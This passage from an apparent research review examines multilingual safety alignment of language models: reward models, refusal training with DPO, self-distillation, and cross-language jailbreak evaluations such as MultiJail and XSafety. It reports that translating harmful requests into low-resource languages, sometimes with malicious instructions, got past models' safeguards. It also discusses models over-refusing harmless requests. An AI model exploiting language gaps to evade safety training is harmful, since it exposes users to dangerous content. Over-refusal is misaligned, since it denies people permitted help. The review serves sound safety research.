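One reason a reward model may improve summaries more easily than safety is that it can only select from the answers a language model writes. A language model usually writes some summaries that are better than others, so a reward model helps if it picks the better ones somewhat more often than chance. To improve safety, it needs refusals to choose from. If a model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time, a batch of 64 answers has only a 47% chance of containing at least one refusal. Otherwise, even a perfect reward model has no refusal to select. The two goals can also conflict, because a reward model that has learned to favour detailed, relevant answers may score dangerous instructions above a refusal.

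However, the language probably matters more than the task. Hong and colleagues' English reward models chose correctly on 83% to 89% of the safety pairs in their four languages, so they could recognise safe answers outside English. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning also worked reasonably well in high-resource languages. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested a low-resource language, so their good results do not contradict the poor ones in Hausa and Igbo. Testing one reward model on both tasks in languages such as Spanish and Hausa would help separate the effect of language from the effect of task.

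Later work on other tasks also suggests that transfer depends on the language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studied reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most of the improvement in one language carried over to others. But transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker, and training data in those languages helped more.

### Rankings are more reliable than scores

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested a wide range of reward models. All of them were less accurate in these languages than in English. The average drop was 3% for general language models prompted to choose between answers, and more than 8% for models trained on preferences. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results, since an English reward model can lose accuracy in Korean and still beat one trained on translated Korean.

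A reward model can rank pairs of answers accurately in several languages and still score the same content differently in each. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used the same benchmark to compare scores across languages. Reward models and model judges tended to give the same content higher scores in languages with less web text. Scores were high in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and low in English, French and Italian. With a single passing score for every language, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. In one example, a reward model scored an answer that accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech. The English version got −4.51 and failed, while the Ukrainian version got 3.57 and passed, even though the model ranked the better answer higher in both languages.

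Gureja and colleagues translated the benchmark with Google Translate and had people check and filter the output, though Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the translations.

How much this matters depends on how developers use the scores. Suppose a reward model adds a positive constant $c$ to every score in Ukrainian. The constant cancels in a comparison of two Ukrainian answers, just as $Z(x)$ does in DPO, so it doesn't affect best-of-n selection or DPO pairs as long as all the answers to a prompt are in the same language. But a safety filter with a fixed passing score would let more harmful text through in Ukrainian. Reinforcement learning could also go wrong, because a model might earn higher scores by switching to Ukrainian.

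Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) relied on this cancellation in *CroCo*. They had two multilingual models write 64 answers to each prompt, used a reward model trained only on English preferences to choose pairs, and then applied DPO. The larger model, EuroLLM-9B, beat its earlier version in all seven main languages, with win rates of 54% to 58%. It also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which suggests that the method can work in some lower-resource languages. But every language was European and used the Latin alphabet. The main judge, a Qwen model, came from the same family as the reward model, so the two may share some biases. With a judge from another company, the gains were smaller, and the 3-billion-parameter model came out slightly worse than before in Danish and English. Zhang and colleagues collected no human judgements.

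### Reusing an English-trained model as the reward model

Since DPO expresses the reward in terms of a model's own probabilities, a model trained with it can also score answers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used this to carry English preferences into other languages. They started with a Llama 3 model that had already gone through DPO in English. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt in, for example, Spanish, and the researchers scored each answer $y$ with

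$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha |y|$$

The first term is the same log ratio as in the DPO loss. The second term penalises long answers, where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The prompt $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English version of the original prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Spanish. The best and worst answers became a new DPO pair, and the researchers ran the process twice.

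Keeping the prompt in English made the scores more accurate. In Spanish, Russian, German and French, the scores agreed with GPT-4o on which answer was better 65% of the time on average. Agreement fell to 56% when the prompt was in the same language as the answer, and to 47% when the model first translated the answer into English. A conventional reward model trained on real multilingual preferences reached 62%, but 100 pairs per language are too few to distinguish that from 65%.

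After two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across English and these four languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. The answers also became longer, and model judges tend to favour longer answers. With a correction for length, the win rate rose less, from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run on lower-resource languages, the uncorrected win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. These tests measured helpfulness, so they do not show whether refusals would transfer in the same way.

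### What translated benchmarks leave out

A translated benchmark tests whether a reward model favors the same responses in Hindi that the original raters chose in English, but it can't show whether Hindi speakers would choose them. Even if the translations are perfect, the prompts were still written for English speakers. M-RewardBench adds to this limitation by removing some prompts about concepts specific to English. Other multilingual benchmarks cover more languages, but wider coverage does not by itself show what speakers of those languages prefer. For example, *mR3* (2025), which trains reward models that reason before scoring, also uses MM-Eval, part of which covers 122 languages.

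Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between the translated answers. At first, the speakers agreed with the English labels 84% of the time in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. Most disagreements involved safety prompts for which a speaker chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as errors, discussed them with the speakers and revised the data, after which agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. This is a reasonable way to check that the labels still apply after translation. But the higher figures aren't independent evidence that native speakers share the original preferences, and some of the supposed errors may have been real differences of opinion.

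Preference training may also make a model less sensitive to such differences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) examined models' internal vectors for answers from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The vectors for chosen and rejected answers formed distinct groups before preference training, but were much less separated or not separated at all in the trained versions.

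Recent training data often has the same limitation as the benchmarks. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses a language model to translate 3,000 English pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback, so the Swahili pairs contain no preferences from Swahili speakers.

*SAGA* (2026) scores text in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian with a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, instead of using translated preferences. Native speakers confirmed that the trained models wrote more grammatically. But a parser can't judge whether an answer is helpful or safe, so developers still need preferences from speakers of the language for those qualities.

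## Refusal training in twelve European languages

Refusals might transfer between languages more easily than good summaries or polite continuations, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline it, in almost any wording. If English training taught a model to do this in other languages too, developers would need safety examples only in English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with DPO in twelve languages and concluded that English training alone is not enough. That is right for the larger of their two models, but the smaller one refused more reliably after training on English pairs than after training on pairs in all twelve languages.

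The experiment started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. An ordinary chat model already declines most such requests, which would leave little improvement to measure. But the altered models had gone through Meta's safety training, and some of its effects may have remained. The experiment could therefore be measuring partly how easily a model recovers old refusals and partly how well it learns new ones.

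### Building and grading the pairs

The dataset, RefusEU, covers English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Language models wrote harmful requests in each language, covering 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and election fraud, and ten styles, such as slang and role play. The researchers kept a request only if two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, both labelled it unsafe. The ordinary Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a refusal to each request, which became the preferred answer, and the altered version wrote the rejected answer. Both classifiers had to label the refusal safe, but only one had to label the rejected answer unsafe.

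This left 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests per language. The test set has 100 requests for each kind of harm. The training set is uneven, with 350 pairs per language on violent crime but only 48 on hate and 35 on suicide and self-harm.

One researcher checked 100 examples per language, using machine translations into English. All 1,200 preferred answers were safe refusals. On average, the researcher judged 81 of the 100 rejected answers per language dangerous, but the count was 96 in Polish and only 57 in German. So in nearly a fifth of the pairs, the model learned to prefer a refusal to an answer that may have been harmless.

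The same two classifiers also graded the models' answers to the test requests, with GPT-4o-mini deciding when they disagreed. Because the training and test requests came from the same process and the same classifiers checked both, the unsafe response rates are probably lower than they would be on unfamiliar requests. But the 8B model also improved on two independent toxicity benchmarks, where its average share of harmful answers fell from 18–19% before retraining to between 1% and 3.3% afterwards, depending on the training data.

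### Four language mixes

The table shows average unsafe response rates. The researchers count the first six languages listed above as high-resource and the other six as low-resource. "Low-resource" is relative here, since the group includes Polish, which Joshi and colleagues put in class 4 of their classification.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 8B, all | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 70B, all |
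|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (altered model) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 59.38% | 67.17% | 68.69% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 2.52% | 1.17% | 9.06% | 5.12% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 3.20% | 0.59% | 5.18% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 2.13% | 1.17% | 2.86% | 2.01% |
| All twelve (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 3.52% | 0.17% | 0.77% | 0.47% |

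Even English-only training removed more than 90% of the unsafe answers on average, so refusals transfer between these languages. The clearest failures were in the 70B model, which still answered 19.80% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% after balanced training. English-only training lowered the Slovenian rate from 73.29%, but a Slovenian speaker would still get far less protection than an English speaker.

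In Krasnodębska and colleagues' table, balanced training gave the lowest rates only for the 70B model, although they write that it did so for both models. For the 8B model, balanced training gave the highest average rate of the four mixes. It worked best in the high-resource languages but worst in the others, with rates of 9.23% in Slovak and 8.89% in Latvian. The toxicity benchmarks don't support the claim either, since English-only training did better than balanced training on one and equally well on the other.

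This is not good evidence that adding languages harms small models. The four averages for the 8B model are within 1.4 percentage points of each other, and the paper reports only one training run for each mix, so a second run might well change their order. The 70B results differ by more, but they have another problem.

### Twelve times as much training

The balanced mix contains twelve times as many pairs as the English mix. Each model trained on its data three times, so balanced training also involved twelve times as many updates. The 70B model may have improved because of the added languages, the additional training or both.

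Training on six high-resource languages instead of English alone increased the data sixfold and lowered the 70B model's rate in the low-resource languages from 9.06% to 5.18%. The mix without English was less than twice as large as the six-language mix, but it included the low-resource languages, and the rate fell to 2.86%. This suggests that pairs in the target language matter. But adding English to that mix made it only 9% larger and lowered the rate again, to 0.77%. More than half of that last drop came from Polish, where the rate fell from 8.25% to 0.55%. It's hard to see why English pairs would matter so much for Polish in particular, so chance may be part of the explanation.

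The 70B model may also have had less English training than the 8B model. The researchers trained it on twice as many processors, with the same number of pairs per processor at a time. If the processors worked on different pairs, as they usually do, the 70B model had about 180 updates on the English mix and the 8B model about 360. This could partly explain why the larger model was, surprisingly, worse in Slovenian.

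Two more runs would help separate these causes, one with 2,889 pairs spread over all twelve languages (about 240 per language) and the other with 34,668 English pairs.

### Training in one language at a time

In a further set of runs, the researchers trained the 8B model on 2,889 pairs in a single language and tested it in all twelve. Training set size is not a problem here because it is the same in every run. The table shows the unsafe response rates for seven of the training languages.

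| Training language | Average of twelve languages | Same language | English | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| French | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| German | 5.8% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Polish | 8.1% | 3.4% | 12.0% | 19.6% |
| Spanish | 8.3% | 0.8% | 6.6% | 23.8% |
| Lithuanian | 15.1% | 5.0% | 26.6% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | 20.8% | 8.1% | 35.0% | 8.1% |

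English was the best single training language. In seven of the other eleven languages, English pairs worked better than pairs in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training (lower is better). Transfer was much weaker in the other direction, as Latvian training left the English rate at 35.0%. The amount of pretraining text may explain these differences, but French did much better than Spanish even though both are high-resource languages.

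The researchers report that safety transfers better between related languages, and give Polish and Czech, and Spanish and Portuguese, as examples. Training on Spanish lowered the Portuguese rate to 1.93%, and training on Portuguese lowered the Spanish rate to 2.07%, but training on English or French lowered both rates further. Polish and Czech also helped each other less than English or French did. Transfer between some other related languages was poor. The Spanish rate was 12.36% after training on Italian, compared with 3.36% after training on German. Lithuanian and Latvian, the only two Baltic languages in the set, transferred weakly to each other. Being related may help somewhat, but the choice of English or French mattered more.

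### What the retrained models lost

The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the request, but the 8B model often switched to another language. Before retraining, about 91% of the 8B model's answers to the test requests were in the right language. After English-only training, this fell to about 68% overall and 23.4% in Slovak.

Language switching may help explain why English-only training looked better in the small model. Fewer than half of that model's answers to harmful requests in Slovenian were in Slovenian, and only 2.09% of all its answers to those requests were unsafe. The 70B model answered in Slovenian, and 19.80% of its answers were unsafe. If the small model was switching to English, the language in which it had learned to refuse, then part of its apparent transfer to Slovenian came from answering in English.

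But training only in English can't be the whole cause of the switching. Language consistency was also about 68% after training on the balanced mix. In French it was 22.3%, even though the mix included 2,889 French refusals. After training on German alone, the model answered only 17.0% of German requests in German. The paper doesn't explain these results, which are the opposite of what one would expect if training examples in a language were enough to make a model answer in it.

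Average accuracy on Global MMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points in either model. Because the test doesn't require the models to write in the language being tested, the researchers also gave them 50 short everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how correctly they did the task. The next table shows the correctness scores in the six low-resource languages.

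| Training data | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (altered model) | 2.05 | 4.15 |
| English only | 1.14 | 3.48 |
| Six high-resource languages | 1.59 | 3.55 |
| All except English | 1.63 | 3.71 |
| All twelve (balanced) | 1.71 | 3.31 |

After English-only training, the 8B model got close to the lowest possible score. The 70B model's score fell most after balanced training, which had made it safest, although its fluency rose from 4.01 to 4.46. Fluent refusals of harmless tasks would produce this pattern, but this is only a possible explanation because the researchers did not measure over-refusal. Their training data would encourage over-refusal, since every request was harmful by design and every preferred answer was a refusal, so the models saw no examples of when to help. Bianchi and colleagues saw over-refusal as a side effect in English.

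By the standard set out at the start, the results of English refusal training partly replicate in these languages. The effect is large in all of them, but for the 70B model it is clearly weaker in Slovenian and Slovak, and in the 8B model the training also reduces language consistency. More balanced data fixed the weakness in Slovenian and Slovak but not the loss of language consistency.

### Learning from the model's own English answers

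Several teams have looked for cheaper ways to extend refusals to more languages. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use a model that already refuses in English as its own teacher. The student sees a harmful request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that sees the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's:

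$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the Bengali request, $x_{\text{en}}$ its English version and $c$ the instruction. The answer has $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The weight $w_t$ is larger where the teacher gives a token high probability and the student gives it low probability, which tends to happen in the parts of an answer that decide whether it is a refusal. The student or the teacher produces the answers during training, so nobody has to write them.

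The team trained four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. One test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests whose translations native speakers checked. The researchers counted nonsensical and irrelevant answers as failures along with unsafe ones, so their figures are stricter than the unsafe response rate. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when the student wrote the answers:

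| Training | Ten-language average | Korean | Swahili | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.21% | 17.46% | 69.52% | 48.17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.48% | 4.76% | 50.79% | 17.65 |
| DPO | 8.44% | 1.90% | 53.33% | 41.53 |
| Self-distillation | 2.03% | 1.27% | 4.13% | 48.16 |

Neither Korean nor Swahili was in the training data. DPO transferred to Korean about as well as self-distillation did, so most of the difference in the average comes from Swahili. The teacher needed both the English request and the instruction to reason in English. With only one of them, the average failure rate was 7% to 8%, and general knowledge fell sharply.

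Self-distillation can't give a model abilities it lacks. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the Swahili failure rate from 94.92% to 63.81% when the teacher generated the answers. The remaining failures comprised unsafe answers (6.67% of all answers) and invalid ones (57.14%). In one example, the model identified a request as harmful in its English reasoning but then produced incoherent Swahili. The method also depends on good English refusals, so it would have little to transfer in the altered Llama models from the RefusEU experiment.

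Tests with harmful requests can't reveal over-refusal. The general knowledge scores are only indirectly reassuring, because a model can answer exam questions normally and still refuse an innocent question about knives.

### Updating a small part of the model

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) keep conventional training data but restrict which parameters can change. They look for neurons that contribute to refusals and for connections between these neurons in neighbouring layers, which they call safety pathways. They then fine-tune the model on refusals in English and in translation, changing only the parameters in its English pathways, which make up less than 1% of the model.

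The method reduced the average unsafe response rate on MultiJail across five languages from 12.32% to 2.29% in Gemma 2 9B and from 34.92% to 4.58% in Llama 3.1 8B. DPO reduced the rates to 11.49% and 17.08%, respectively. The method also reduced unsafe responses in languages missing from the training data. When the researchers left out each of Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali in turn, Gemma's average rate in the missing language fell from 10.10% to 3.87%.

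It is less clear that the choice of parameters explains the improvement. The researchers tested their method in twelve languages against LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters, and against updates to randomly chosen pathways of the same size.

| Model | Before | Random pathways | LoRA | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.93% | 9.61% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
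| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.91% | 8.96% | 5.94% | 4.97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.11% | 26.94% | 24.90% | 8.29% |

Targeting the pathways made a big difference in Qwen but none in Gemma compared with LoRA. In Llama, even random pathways gave most of the benefit.

The team also tested English-only data. In Gemma, it lowered the MultiJail rate to 3.87%, close to the 2.29% reached with several languages. In Qwen, the rate was 23.39% with English-only data and 8.29% with several languages. As in the RefusEU experiment, how much worse the results were with only English depended heavily on the model. Refusal training may also transfer less to the weakest languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that, in one Qwen model, languages share the internal signal for refusal mainly where the model already refuses reliably.

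Miao and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen, the model in which the method had the clearest advantage. XSTest was written in English, so these results are weak evidence about harmless requests in Bengali or Swahili. The models also refused fewer than 1% of the questions in a multilingual knowledge test, but those questions hardly resemble harmful requests.

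Both teams report that their own method beat many alternatives, but these rankings deserve some caution. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, was the best of the older methods for Llama 3, cutting the average MultiJail failure rate from 21.21% to 6.09%. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, it slightly raised the rate for Llama 3.1, from 34.92% to 36.26%. The model versions, languages and training data differ, but the disagreement is large enough to suggest that the results of older methods depend on how carefully researchers set them up.

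### Training on harmless requests as well

The most direct remedy for over-refusal is to train on harmless requests that look like the harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generate both kinds from templates. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks and translates the rest. It can then fill the blanks with harmful terms, local terms, or harmless terms that turn the request into an ordinary question. From 2,500 English requests, they produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages.

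They fine-tuned several chat models on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to the harmless requests and general instruction data. They then ran DPO on pairs of each fine-tuned model's own answers. The table shows results on prompts built from HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, in 60 languages. Each cell gives the rate before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO.

| Model | Unsafe response rate | Over-refusal |
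|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |

Fine-tuning alone made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests, even though the data included examples of helpful answers. DPO then reduced over-refusal in all of them. Both Apertus models ended up safer and more helpful on these prompts than they were at the start, and Llama came close to its original over-refusal rate. Olmo became much safer but still refused about one harmless request in five. Unsafe response rates alone would not show this difference between Olmo and Llama.

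The gains in languages outside the training set were close to those in the 44 languages, which also supports cross-lingual transfer. The main drawback was a drop in mathematics performance. The four models scored between 7 and 16 percentage points lower on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The researchers suspect that their general instruction data partly caused the drop.

Olmo's over-refusal figures may be too high, because some of the requests labelled harmless may be harmful, which would make refusing them reasonable. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of eleven languages to check a sample. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful. The automatic pipeline had approved all the sampled requests labelled harmless, so a developer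 using similar data would need speakers of each language to check the harmless half at least as carefully as the harmful half.

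## Whether deployed models are less safe outside English

The refusal experiments compared models before and after training. Most people use finished commercial models whose training data is secret, so researchers can only send them harmful requests in several languages and count the harmful answers. In 2023 and 2024, such tests found that models were much less safe outside English, especially in low-resource languages. Two large evaluations since then had more mixed results. In one, more than a third of the tested configurations were least safe in English.

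### The finding of 2023 and 2024

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, the set of harmful requests that two of the refusal studies above also used. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards. When the researchers combined the requests with malicious instructions, the unsafe response rate reached 80.9% for ChatGPT and 40.7% for GPT-4.

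*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages.

| Model | English | Average of other languages | Least safe language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | Bengali, 37.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | Japanese, 29.9% |
| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 23.6% | Hindi, 36.5% |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | Bengali, 81.6% |

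English was the safest language for all four models. The grading was fairly rough, because ChatGPT judged the answers after Google Translate had translated them into English, and human checkers agreed with it 88.5% of the time. Errors at that rate could affect small gaps, such as the one between Vicuna's 6.0% in English and 9.4% in French, but they can hardly explain the difference between 1.0% and 37.4%.

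Wang and colleagues also found that prompts such as one telling ChatGPT to "think in English" and then answer in the original language reduced its unsafe answers outside English by 42%. So the model could identify many of these requests as harmful, but often failed to when working directly in the other language.

The standard view is still that safety weaknesses increase significantly in low-resource languages, as Lemofouet and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review. One of their main examples is a 2023 experiment in which harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages.

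### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a much larger test. They sent the MultiJail requests in ten languages to 16 models from five companies, testing each model at up to four randomness settings. Each of the 61 resulting configurations answered every request ten times, for a total of 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe.

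An unsafe response rate doesn't show why a model fails. A high rate in Swahili could mean that the model is unsafe in general, that Swahili is difficult for every model, or that a few requests happen to work unusually well in Swahili. To separate these causes, the researchers used item response theory, a type of statistical model from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the configurations are the test-takers, the requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. For request $i$, configuration $j$ and language $L$:

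$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in DPO.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How safe the configuration is in general |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer the configuration is in this language than in English (negative if less safe) |
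| $\beta_i$ | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | Extra difficulty of the language, for all requests |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Extra difficulty of this one request in this one language |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition. If $\alpha$ is 1, $\theta$ is 2 and everything else is zero, the probability of a safe answer in English is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. In a language with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, it drops to $\sigma(2 - 1.5) = 0.62$, so the chance of an unsafe answer rises from 12% to 38%. A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve steeper. With an $\alpha$ of 2.72, the average in the study, the two probabilities would be 0.996 and 0.80. If the configuration had a $\delta$ of 1.5 in the second language, this would cancel the added difficulty, and the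 two languages would have the same unsafe response rate for different reasons.

Separating these terms requires data from many configurations, because $\tau$ affects the same request in every configuration while $\delta$ affects every request in one configuration. Even then, the data can't distinguish raising $\tau$ by one for every request in Swahili from raising $\gamma$ by one. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as "anchors" the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and assumed that $\tau$ was close to zero for them. In simulations, this method worked well when about as many requests became harder as became easier. But when half of all requests became harder and none became easier, it did worse than choosing anchors at random. The estimates of $\tau$ therefore depend much more on assumptions than the plain counts of unsafe answers do.

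The full model ranked safe held-out answers above unsafe ones 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple table of past rates for each request in each language. The full model did slightly worse than the table (83% against 86%) on a family of models that was not in the data used to fit it.

### English as the least safe language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the unsafe response rate was higher in English than in any other language. Zhang and colleagues call this the English reversal. It was heavily concentrated in certain model families.

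| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe response rate across ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

The four settings of one model are not independent tests, so the count of models is more informative. When the researchers used only one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English. Four of these were Grok models, and the other two were among the twelve non-Grok models. If every language were equally safe, each model would have a one in ten chance of doing worst in English, so about one of the twelve would do so by luck. The evidence for a real reversal outside Grok is therefore weak. But if the older finding held, no model would do worst in English, so the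 two non-Grok models don't quite fit it either.

Grok gave unsafe responses much more often in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). Most of the difference came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions were also less safe in English, but their rates were much lower, at 10.0% and 6.8%.

English also had the highest unsafe response rate when Zhang and colleagues combined all 61 configurations, but Grok probably explains this. Its configurations make up about a quarter of the data and add nearly six percentage points to the combined English rate, but about three to the Bengali rate. A set of models with fewer Grok versions might well have produced a different order of languages.

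The GPT models often followed the older pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. Consistent with this, the estimates of $\delta$ show the GPT and Claude families as generally less safe outside English and the Grok and DeepSeek families as safer.

### Refusals, misunderstandings and a second dataset

A model might seem safer in Javanese only because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok, the only model family that showed signs of the problem, by using GPT-4.1 mini to find answers that suggested it hadn't understood the language. These made up 2.2% of answers in the three low-resource languages, and removing them barely changed the results.

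| Language | Grok, before correction | Grok, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The check would mainly catch obvious failures, such as an answer asking for a translation. A model that only half understood a request and refused because of an alarming word would still count as having understood. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the configurations that were least safe in English. The models complied in detail in English but gave short refusals in the low-resource languages, which suggests that most of the refusals were real.

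They then repeated the test on about 3,000 prompts from XSafety and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. The total stayed the same because eight GPT configurations joined the list and eight Grok configurations dropped off it. Some of these changes may be noise, because the rerun used only one answer per prompt, and the researchers' simulation had shown that single answers reveal the underlying pattern much less clearly than ten do.

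The second dataset still helps test one explanation of the reversal. English speakers wrote the MultiJail requests, so the English versions may be more effective than the translations. Zhang and colleagues doubt this because the reversal also appeared with XSafety. They describe both datasets as written in English, but Wang and colleagues took 13 of XSafety's 14 categories from a Chinese dataset, so most of its English prompts are translations. The rerun is therefore stronger evidence against this explanation than Zhang and colleagues suggest. However, half of the Grok configurations no longer did worst in English, so the original English wording may explain part of Grok's result on MultiJail.

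Nobody has identified the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently, which would fit the differences between families.

### Translation errors in the tests

If a translation makes a harmful request sound harmless, models will probably answer it more often and look less safe in that language. Native speakers translated MultiJail's requests, but the translations still contain errors. Zhang and colleagues had speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 of the translations. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, about 11% in total.

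These errors explain little of the overall pattern. Automatic measures of translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with $\tau$, accounting for roughly 1% of its variation. But a few bad translations had large effects. The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme values of $\tau$. In Bengali, for example, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up, and a question about selling illegal drugs became one about medicine.

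The car request also strongly affects another of the paper's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps between languages involve physical harms such as theft and weapons. Theft ranks first, with an average $\tau$ of 4.02 for its entries among the 100 highest values. However, seven of those 18 entries are the car request in different languages, with values between 5.03 and 8.56. The other eleven average about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which the researchers cite as a category with small gaps. Theft in general therefore probably doesn't have unusually large gaps, though the result for weapons (2.70) doesn't depend on the car request.

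Some requests also produced different results even when translated well. Native speakers looked at 30 requests with a perfect translation score and an extreme $\tau$, and thought that 12 involved a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to an American agency. Better translation would not fix this, which is one reason to use localised prompts.

### Ten languages with human graders

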